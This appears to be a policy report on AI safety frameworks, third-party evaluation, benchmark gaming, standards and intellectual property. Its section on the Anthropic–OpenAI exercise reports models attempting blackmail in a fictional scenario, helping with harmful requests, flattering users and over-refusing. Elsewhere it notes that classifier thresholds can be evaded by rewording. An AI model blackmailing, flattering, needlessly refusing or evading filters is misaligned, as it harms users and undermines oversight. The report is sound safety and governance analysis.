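In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

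Before OpenAI adopted the idea, Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Meta's framework, from February 2025, applies its threshold only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, added a provision that lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. The companies may have copied each other or reacted separately to the same competition.

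These clauses make each company's standards depend partly on the least careful of its capable rivals. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 19 percent with two rivals and 69 percent with eleven. Having more companies in the market gives each one more good practices to copy, but also makes it more likely that a rival's release will allow it to relax its standards. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless company's limits how far its standards could fall, although it could still relax them considerably.

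Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development even if others did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced safety goals that are public but not binding, and risk reports on the company's models every three to six months.

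Anthropic gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had weak evidence for persuading others to act. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Some safeguards Anthropic would eventually need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might also be impossible for one company to achieve. One executive said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

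Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets out the strategic argument more fully. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Gan's race model supports part of this, since a lab that delays alone falls behind. But Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened a commitment because of what it expected competitors to do. It also promises to follow its stricter recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so, which could help raise standards across the industry if companies can check on each other.

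How much Anthropic gave up is also disputed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. Reviewers for the Index were harsher, accusing the industry of moving the goalposts and finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the companies did so before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

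Anthropic explained its changes at length, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification when xAI changed "would" to "may" in its commitments and dropped external testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed several numerical thresholds, also without clearly explaining why. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such changes correct a mistake or make a release easier.

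### Why the companies differ

Firm size explains little of the variation. Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind's parent company have long experience of corporate governance, but their AI frameworks scored below those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are younger companies. Z.ai placed above xAI in the Index with revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Lack of money may matter more for small developers such as Magic and Cohere, whose frameworks scored 11 and 8 percent, though G42's scored 24 percent.

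Market position fits the results somewhat better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the top three in the Index, all train frontier models, and journalists and governments watch them closely. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models face less pressure to publish detailed plans. But xAI, which also competes at the frontier, fell from fourth to seventh place in the Index within a few months.

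National law cannot explain the whole pattern either. The three companies that failed the Index come from the United States, China and Europe, and the European one, Mistral, came last even though the European Union regulates AI more strictly than most places. Law still seems to have some effect, since the Index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, and American companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A company's home country also doesn't determine all the laws it must obey, because European rules apply to American companies that sell in Europe.

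The GLM-5.2 results match the earlier prediction that companies adopt methods more readily when customers benefit, though none of these studies measures what customers want. The model was better at resisting hijacking, which harms the customer running an agent, than at withholding sensitive biological information, which could harm outsiders. Amazon's strength in security also fits the prediction, since business customers of its cloud service ask about encryption. One model and one company are weak evidence, however, and resistance to known hijacking attacks may simply be easier to build.

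Deliberate choice best explains some of the gap in governance. xAI had already written stricter terms for external testing, and Google DeepMind had already named its oversight councils, so neither needed a competitor to disclose these practices or provide access to them. Choice explains less about safeguards against losing control of an advanced system, for which the median score was 6 percent and the highest was 30 percent.

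## Who writes, runs and owns AI safety evaluations

Comparisons between AI companies depend on the quality of the tests used, and the companies control much of the testing. For an evaluation to become a standard, someone has to write the tasks, get access to a model, run the test and report the result, and then other organisations have to adopt the procedure. A developer that controls any of these steps can affect what outsiders learn about its models.

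### Writing the tasks

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs the benchmarks, or published sets of test tasks, that 11 AI developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9 percent worked in industry, 39 percent in academia and 0.4 percent in government. The industry share of writers was 64.5 percent for benchmarks that first appeared in 2025 and that Western developers highlighted.

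The choice of tasks can decide which model looks safer, and two companies can each honestly defend the mix that favors their own model. Suppose model A gives dangerous answers to 2 percent of plainly worded harmful requests and 40 percent of disguised ones, and model B's rates are 6 and 15 percent. If 95 percent of the tasks are plainly worded and the rest are disguised, A looks safer, with 3.9 percent dangerous answers against 6.5 percent for B. If half the tasks are disguised, B looks safer, with 10.5 percent against 21 percent for A.

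The small number of developers has not led to common tests. Baack and his co-authors counted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2 percent were each used by only one developer. Developers also presented the same benchmark as evidence of different skills, sometimes from one release to the next. The few benchmarks in wide use, such as GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, test scientific knowledge and programming. The study left out the safety results in model cards, so it describes what companies choose to advertise more than how they test for danger.

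A large developer knows more than an outside test writer about how people misuse its products and what its unreleased models can do. If it keeps the tests it builds from this knowledge private, smaller companies may not know what to look for. But if it publishes the questions, any developer can train a model on them and raise the model's score without making it safer.

### Getting access to a model

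Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims, need the developer's permission to do more than a customer can. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests to a model and read the answers.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning.
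- White-box access adds the model's parameters and all its internal activity.
- Outside-the-box access covers other material, including training data, company documents and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

Most evaluators have only black-box access. They rarely get a model more than a few weeks before release, and often have only days to test it. Some developers allow so few requests that thorough testing is difficult, or change the model during the test, which can invalidate earlier results. Companies often decline to rule out training on the evaluator's questions. The British and American government institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, have had deeper access in some pilots, but evaluators rarely, if ever, see training data or a model's internal activity.

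The terms of an evaluator's access to a model are usually in a confidential contract, which can limit what the evaluator tests and publishes. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Evaluators also depend on developers for part of their income, and the rest comes from philanthropy. Brundage and colleagues describe this dependence as a pressure evaluators may face, which is weaker evidence than a documented case of softened findings. Some of these researchers work for evaluators, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know the contracts first-hand.

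Concentration makes evaluators more dependent on each developer that pays them. If one client leaves, an evaluator paid equally by four developers loses a quarter of its income, while one paid equally by 20 loses 5 percent. Brundage and colleagues compare the problem to that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it. After Enron collapsed in scandal, American law restricted accounting firms from selling both services to the same client.

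When there are few developers, however, one evaluator can examine much of the frontier. Brundage and colleagues expect evaluators that work with several companies to compare those companies' practices and pass on the good ones, much as INPO's inspectors do among nuclear plants. Confidential contracts limit this. An evaluator can use what it learns from one client to improve its own methods, but may not be able to tell the next client what the first did.

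Evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on this kind of testing. METR has between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research between 15 and 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with evaluators, but Meta, Mistral and xAI have worked with them less consistently, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before their release. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index, OpenAI leads on risk assessment partly because of its varied external testing.

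Google DeepMind uses outside evaluators but generally does not name them, so a smaller company cannot easily find out whom to hire, even if it reads everything DeepMind publishes.

### When rivals test each other

A rival developer has the staff and computing power to test a frontier model, and doesn't rely on its competitor for income. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results on 27 August.

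*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of an exercise in which the two companies tested each other's models. Anthropic compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the other's tests could run. In Anthropic's main test, one AI model played users and invented situations, and another scored how the tested model responded. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

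GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on most tests, but it wrongly refused requests in about 4 percent of a set of extreme scenarios, compared with under 1 percent for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In a separate fictional scenario, which Anthropic had to modify for these models, o3 attempted blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

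OpenAI (2025) published the other half. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, including Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

The comparison was not entirely fair. Anthropic had designed its tools for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6 percent of transcripts. Anthropic could not see the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work well with that model. A Claude model also did the scoring, although it usually could not see which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues therefore looked for broad patterns rather than a precise ranking of the models.

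The companies tested models that were already on sale, so the exercise could not delay an unsafe release. But Anthropic reported learning about weaknesses in its own models and finding ways to improve its tests. The direct competitors did share safety knowledge, though it was mainly knowledge of flaws, and each company kept using its own procedures.

Anthropic expects such exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and thinks releasing tests openly is easier to extend to others. Neither company appears to have published a second round. Mutual testing is practical only within a small group, because every developer has to test every other one. Two companies would need two sets of tests, four would need 12, and the 47 language model developers that the OECD counted would need 2,162.

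### Choosing which results to report

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, people judge which of two anonymous answers to the same question is better. The leaderboard measures preference, not safety, but it is a well-documented example of large developers getting better terms from a shared evaluation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

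"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper, found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

Reporting only the best of several versions' scores inflates the result, even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose random error gives each version's score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, a single version will score its true rating, the best of 10 will score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four companies on the Arena, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

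Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. This difference is within the margin of error, but a developer that can hide the lower score still benefits. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Some of the gain can be genuine, because a developer that tests different versions may find one that people prefer.

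Large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2 percent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, but no model from Reka, a small developer, appeared in more than 3.3 percent.

When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer that gets more Arena data can therefore climb the ranking without making a much better model.

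The Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found it had almost stopped showing 205, of which 64 percent were open-weight or fully open-source. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions at a time, perhaps three. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of the study and said all developers were welcome to submit more models.

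Selective reporting would be more serious in a safety test. If an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing each attempt by luck, a developer that can try five times has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass. A reader who sees only that pass cannot judge how likely it was to be luck unless the evaluator reports the number of attempts.

### Sharing the tools

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, in May 2024. Inspect gives a model its tasks, scores the answers and records what happened, so other organisations can more easily repeat the test or run it on a different model. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

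Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing system on Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that the benefit of using Inspect will grow if others adopt it too. Each new user may add tests or fix faults, and more than 240 people have now contributed.

Whether the developers themselves use the tool is harder to establish. UK AISI reported in 2024 that frontier laboratories were among the contributors, but a company can contribute code without using the tool to decide whether to release a model. The Institute's later account lists evaluators and other governments as users but does not name any frontier developer.

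Anthropic released its own tool, Petri, in October 2025. According to The Decoder, it runs on Inspect and automates the method from the exercise with OpenAI, using one model to create situations and another to judge the responses. Anthropic had used earlier versions of these auditing models in that exercise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for a model to recognise.

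The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri, a tool developed by Anthropic, a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies will trust the results. Anthropic does not name a rival developer that uses Petri. Meridian's founder also created Inspect, and Meridian helps develop both tools. The handover reduces Anthropic's control, but much of the testing now depends on software from one small non-profit.

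AILuminate is a finished benchmark, with its own questions and grades, that the industry consortium MLCommons developed to test how chatbots respond to 12 kinds of hazard. After an early version revealed many flaws, more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the next version, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). The paper *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists contributors from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind and the European Commission's AI Office.

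The working group has included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons has tested 109 models. MLCommons (2025) says that in its May 2025 round it did not show any developer the questions in advance or give any developer access to the model that judged the answers. Developers could therefore help design the benchmark without being able to train for that test.

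Most AILuminate grades depend on a reference model. A model rates "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. If the reference gives unsafe answers 2 percent of the time, a model at 1.2 percent is "Good" and one at 0.8 percent is "Very Good". Whoever chooses the reference therefore helps set the standard. According to Stanford HAI, several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers used jailbreaks.

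### Who owns the evaluators and the platforms

A developer or its supplier can also buy the organisation that others rely on for testing. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia also makes its own models, and researchers use Hugging Face to share models, test questions and leaderboards.

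A promise of openness matters most to people who download models. It may not cover who can see which private models a company stores on the site, or how the site ranks Nvidia's models against others. An outside body could check a promise on these points more easily if Nvidia put it in a contract or a published policy.

Meta's investment in Scale AI shows that customers may leave a supplier after a competitor buys a stake in it, even if the supplier promises to stay independent. Scale prepared training data for several competing developers and ran leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company, and Scale's chief executive went to work for Meta. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data, but Google and OpenAI reportedly moved work elsewhere. A neutral supplier can spread good practices among rival developers only while they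 trust it.

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project and is now a company that sells evaluation services to model developers, so it depends for income on some of the companies it ranks.

Several developers may also rely on the same independent supplier. In 2026 Meta and Google both tied incidents to tests run with Irregular, a security company that Brundage and colleagues include among the few specialised private evaluators. One supplier can therefore be involved in problems at more than one company, although the connection alone does not establish whether Irregular, the developers or both were at fault.

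Suppose each evaluator has a 5 percent chance each year of making a serious error in how it sets up tests. If four developers each use a different evaluator, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19 percent, but the chance that all four are is less than 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same evaluator, both chances are 5 percent. Sharing an evaluator makes errors less frequent, but each error affects all four developers at once. A single correction can also protect all four, provided the evaluator is free to tell them about it.

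### From common practice to formal standards

Companies can ignore an open tool, but formal standards are harder to avoid once customers and regulators expect them. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. Experts, many of whom work for companies, write the drafts. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. No single company can outvote the rest, but a multinational can have employees in several national delegations.

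ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have policies, assess risks and audit itself. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but it is little evidence of how the company's newest model would perform on a test for dangerous capabilities.

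A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is writing standards for the EU's AI Act. It missed its original deadline of April 2025. If the European Commission formally accepts a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the law, so the people who write the standard can influence what the law requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that just over half the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

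In the United States, CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance. CAISI's predecessor started a consortium to help develop testing methods. Its founding members included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, METR, MLCommons, universities and civil society groups (NIST, 2024). Wide membership gives small organisations a chance to object, but large companies can more easily pay someone to attend every meeting.

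Two US Supreme Court cases show how established companies can manipulate a standard. The first, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), concerned a boiler safety code that most states had written into law. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, and a newcomer, Hydrolevel, had won a customer from it with a version that had a time delay.

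A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He and the chairman helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and the chairman wrote the official reply, which implied that devices with such delays were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. The Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme, because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

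*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose after Indian Head, which made plastic pipe for electrical wiring, proposed that a widely used electrical code permit such pipe. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that the antitrust laws did not apply because they were only trying to influence governments, which often adopted the code. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had financial reasons to restrain competition.

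AI companies could use both methods. A committee might write a neutral rule that a model must resist "common" jailbreaks, and a developer's employee might then interpret "common" to cover attacks that a rival's model handles badly. Developers could also fill a committee with employees and partners who vote for a test that only a company with expensive private data can run. Either method would be easier to hide in AI than in the boiler case, because fewer outsiders have the access they need to check whether a technical objection is sound.

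aicentral argues that the largest laboratories already have this kind of power, since a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. It gives no example of a threshold that blocked a rival. The companies' safety frameworks still set different thresholds, and a developer can usually release a model whatever another company's framework requires. The risk would grow if a law or a major customer made one group's test compulsory.

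### The case for a few large firms

Large developers have a good argument for settling standards among themselves. They have the most capable models, so they encounter new dangers first, and they can pay for the specialists and computing that serious tests require. If the few companies that make most of the sales accept a procedure, evaluators have a reason to learn it, and smaller developers can copy it without paying for the original work. A large committee may take years to agree, while new models appear every few months. A test finished two model generations late may measure a danger that developers have already dealt with and miss a more important one.

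OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, well before any formal standard required them to, which gives this argument some support. The mutual testing exercise also took only a few months.

But companies can start something quickly without agreeing on a common test. The three companies' frameworks still measure different things, and the two that tested each other used separate procedures. Baack and colleagues studied 11 developers, a small group by the standards of most industries, and found that they had few tests in common. Even when there are few companies, strong rivalry gives each one a reason to prefer the test on which it does best.

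Inspect and AILuminate show that a government or a broad consortium can also move quickly. MLCommons released both the early and corrected versions of its benchmark in 2024, with contributors from dozens of organisations. Large developers supplied expertise to AILuminate, but none owned it or saw the questions in advance. Evaluators adopted Inspect because it saved them work, and they did not first need competing laboratories to agree on anything.

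## Patents, trade secrets and terms of use

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect under a licence that lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. A company that develops a safety method or a test can instead patent it, which discloses the method but can block its adoption. It can also keep the details secret, or restrict access through terms that limit how customers use its products.

### Patents and pledges

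A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years from the filing date. In return, the inventor must describe it well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish the application after 18 months. Publication can help an invention spread. In *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (2018), Deepak Hegde and Hong Luo studied an American law that extended the 18-month rule to applications that would previously have stayed secret until the patent was granted. After the law took effect, companies licensed biomedical inventions about ten months sooner on average.

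The 18 months before the patent office publishes an application is a long time in AI. Open-weight models recently took only 4 to 7 months to match closed ones in cyber capability. A developer can disclose a method much sooner by publishing a paper.

American courts may also refuse to protect some safety methods. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because a computer carries it out. A federal appeals court held in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data isn't patentable either. A new training procedure might pass these tests, but a rule for scoring a chatbot's answers might not. Even a valid patent is hard to enforce when the patent owner cannot see which methods a rival uses to train models on its own servers.

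OpenAI had a reputation for relying on secrecy rather than patents, but IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) counted eleven OpenAI patents and applications published that year and noted that the company was seeking unusually fast approval. Patents it obtained in early 2024 cover inserting text into a document, generating images from descriptions and connecting a chatbot to other software, which are product features rather than safety methods.

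Safety patents are harder to count because a patent office may class a filter under text processing or computer security, and most applications filed since the spring of 2025 are still unpublished because of the 18-month delay. Google has held an American patent on a version of the transformer since 2019. Its rivals have still built their products on transformers, though the patent may not cover their versions.

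OpenAI has also pledged to use its patents "only defensively", which means holding them mainly to countersue anyone who sues first. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to 11 October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), the pledge lasts only while the other party does not threaten or bring a claim, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

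MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), an analysis by a patent law firm, argues that the exceptions to OpenAI's patent pledge are so broad that the pledge means little. The word "claim" is not limited to patents, so a small developer that sued OpenAI over copyright might lose its protection. A competitor that took OpenAI's customers might also count as harming the company. Crouch (2024), a patent scholar, compares the pledge to one that Tesla's Elon Musk made in 2014 and suggests it may be mainly public relations.

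It is also unclear whether a court would hold OpenAI to its promise. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* quotes Ghosh, a law professor, who doubts that the pledge has legal backing and points out that OpenAI could still sue under copyright, trade secret or contract law. *OpenAI's patent pledge* examines the pledge in light of a dispute between Moderna and Pfizer and BioNTech, in which the UK High Court became the first court to analyse such a pledge. Moderna had promised during the Covid pandemic not to enforce certain vaccine patents, and later narrowed the promise. A developer that builds its safeguards around someone else's patented method would have to allow for the possibility that the patent owner will do the same.

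### A patent inside an evaluation standard

A patent matters more if nobody can meet a standard without using the invention. Lawyers call this a standard-essential patent.

Suppose a standards body adopts a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one developer has patented the procedure that scores the answers. Before adopting the test, the body could have chosen another procedure that cost $50,000 more per model tested, so a licence was worth at most $50,000 per model. If a law then requires every developer to pass this test, a rival that expects to earn $20 million from a new model might pay nearly that much for a licence. The patent's owner could charge for the legal need to use the invention as well as for the invention itself.

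Standards bodies try to prevent this before they adopt a standard. ISO and IEC ask patent owners whether they will license an essential patent for free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an owner refuses both, the standard can't rely on its patent.

Companies still disagree about what counts as a reasonable royalty. In *Microsoft v. Motorola* (2013), Motorola asked for 2.25 percent of the price of Microsoft products that used Motorola's video and wireless patents, or over $4 billion a year. A federal judge set the royalty at about $1.8 million. Microsoft could afford the lawsuit, but a small AI developer that couldn't might pay an inflated fee or drop the product.

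Even a reasonable flat fee takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, so a body that wants small developers to use its test has good reason to insist on free licences.

### What developers keep secret

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection does not expire or require disclosure. But it does not stop a rival from discovering the same information independently or working it out by studying a lawfully obtained product.

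Companies often publish a safety method but keep secret some of what they used to build it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company trained its classifiers on synthetic data, meaning examples that a model wrote. A rival can therefore generate examples from its own rules about dangerous content instead of obtaining Anthropic's, but it needs a model that can write good examples and specialists to check them.

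Keeping test questions secret can make a test more reliable. Suppose a model answers safely on 70 percent of a 200-question test. If half the questions leak and the developer trains the model to answer those 100 safely, the score rises to 85 percent, although the model is no safer on questions it hasn't seen. Questions about making a virus more dangerous can also help an attacker, especially if the test includes correct answers.

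Thresholds are sensitive for a similar reason. An attacker who can run a classifier privately and knows that it blocks anything scoring above 0.6 can reword a request until it scores 0.59. Releasing a classifier openly, as Meta did with Llama Guard, helps small companies protect their products but also lets attackers practise on it and find its weak points.

A neutral organisation can keep test questions secret from every developer, as MLCommons did with AILuminate. But if a developer keeps its own test secret, outsiders have to trust both the questions and the score.

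California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, lets developers remove material from published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic can give outside reviewers a risk report with few or no deletions and have them comment on it publicly.

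The usefulness of a redacted report depends on what the company removed. If a report disclosed that a classifier stopped 480 of 500 attacks but left out the attacks themselves, readers could still compare that 96 percent with another company's result, provided the tests were similar. If the report left out the percentage and kept only a general description of the classifier, rivals would learn that the method exists but not whether it was worth copying. The California law allows deletions for both commercial secrecy and public safety, and readers often can't tell which was the real reason.

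### What customers agree to

Developers can also control knowledge by restricting what customers do with their models. The table compares terms that four companies used in 2024 and 2025. Companies revise such terms often, so the wording may have changed since.

| Company | Training other models | Testing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users may not "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Users may not "bypass any protective measures" |
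| Anthropic | Customers may not "train competing AI models" | Jailbreaking requires "prior authorization" |
| Google, for its Gemini programming interface | Customers may not develop "models that compete with the Services" | Users may not circumvent safety filters, but Google may make exceptions for scientific work |
| Meta, for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Users may train other models, but must begin the name of any they distribute with "Llama" | Users of Llama 3.2 may not intentionally circumvent safety measures |

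A rule against training competing models also covers training them to be safe. Suppose a small company wants its model to refuse dangerous requests as reliably as a leading model does. It could send the leading model thousands of such requests and train its own model on the refusals, but three of the four companies would treat this as a breach if the small company's model competed with theirs. OpenAI's business terms had an exception that let customers use its models' outputs to train classifiers, such as safety filters, as long as they did not distribute the classifiers.

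Such a term has limited a model's use in at least one documented case. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. They prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms banned developing competing models.

Market concentration makes these restrictions harder to avoid. If each supplier independently has an 80 percent chance of banning competitors from training on its outputs, the chance that all of them do is 51 percent with three suppliers and 11 percent with ten. A small company may need only one supplier that allows it. Meta prohibited the use of Llama 2 outputs to improve other language models, but dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

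Restrictions on testing limit what outsiders can discover. A researcher who jailbreaks a model without permission risks losing the account that the research depends on, even if the terms allow publication. In its publication policy, OpenAI welcomed research on weaknesses in its models. Google Cloud let customers publish benchmark results if they gave enough detail for others to repeat the tests and let Google test the customers' own products in return. The second condition poses little risk to a university but may deter a competitor that doesn't want its product examined.

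### The 2024 decision on AI research

Copyright law can also restrict testing. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

Researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including by testing them for bias and harmful outputs. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, advised against it in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that she recognised the research was important but found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control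 of their online platforms, not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". The Librarian of Congress accepted her advice in October 2024.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had taken the opposite position. Its advice to the Copyright Office covered AI trustworthiness research (NTIA, 2024), and Law360 reports that NTIA would have supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research.

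An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) explained that the Office refused the exemption without judging the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* therefore presents the decision as welcome confirmation that common methods of testing AI do not break this law. But a developer can still close a researcher's account for breaching its terms. The exemption would not have prevented this, so researchers need a separate remedy to protect them from the companies.

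The next round of Section 1201 rulemaking has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review. The Office has grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes and will take comments until 22 March 2027.

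Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, that the exemption for good-faith security research is set for renewal, as are two for researchers at non-profit institutions who analyse large collections of text or film. Gayed quotes the Copyright Office as agreeing that these researchers may bypass digital locks to assemble training data for AI models. That could help a university build its own safety classifier, but it doesn't give it access to a company's model.

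### Distillation

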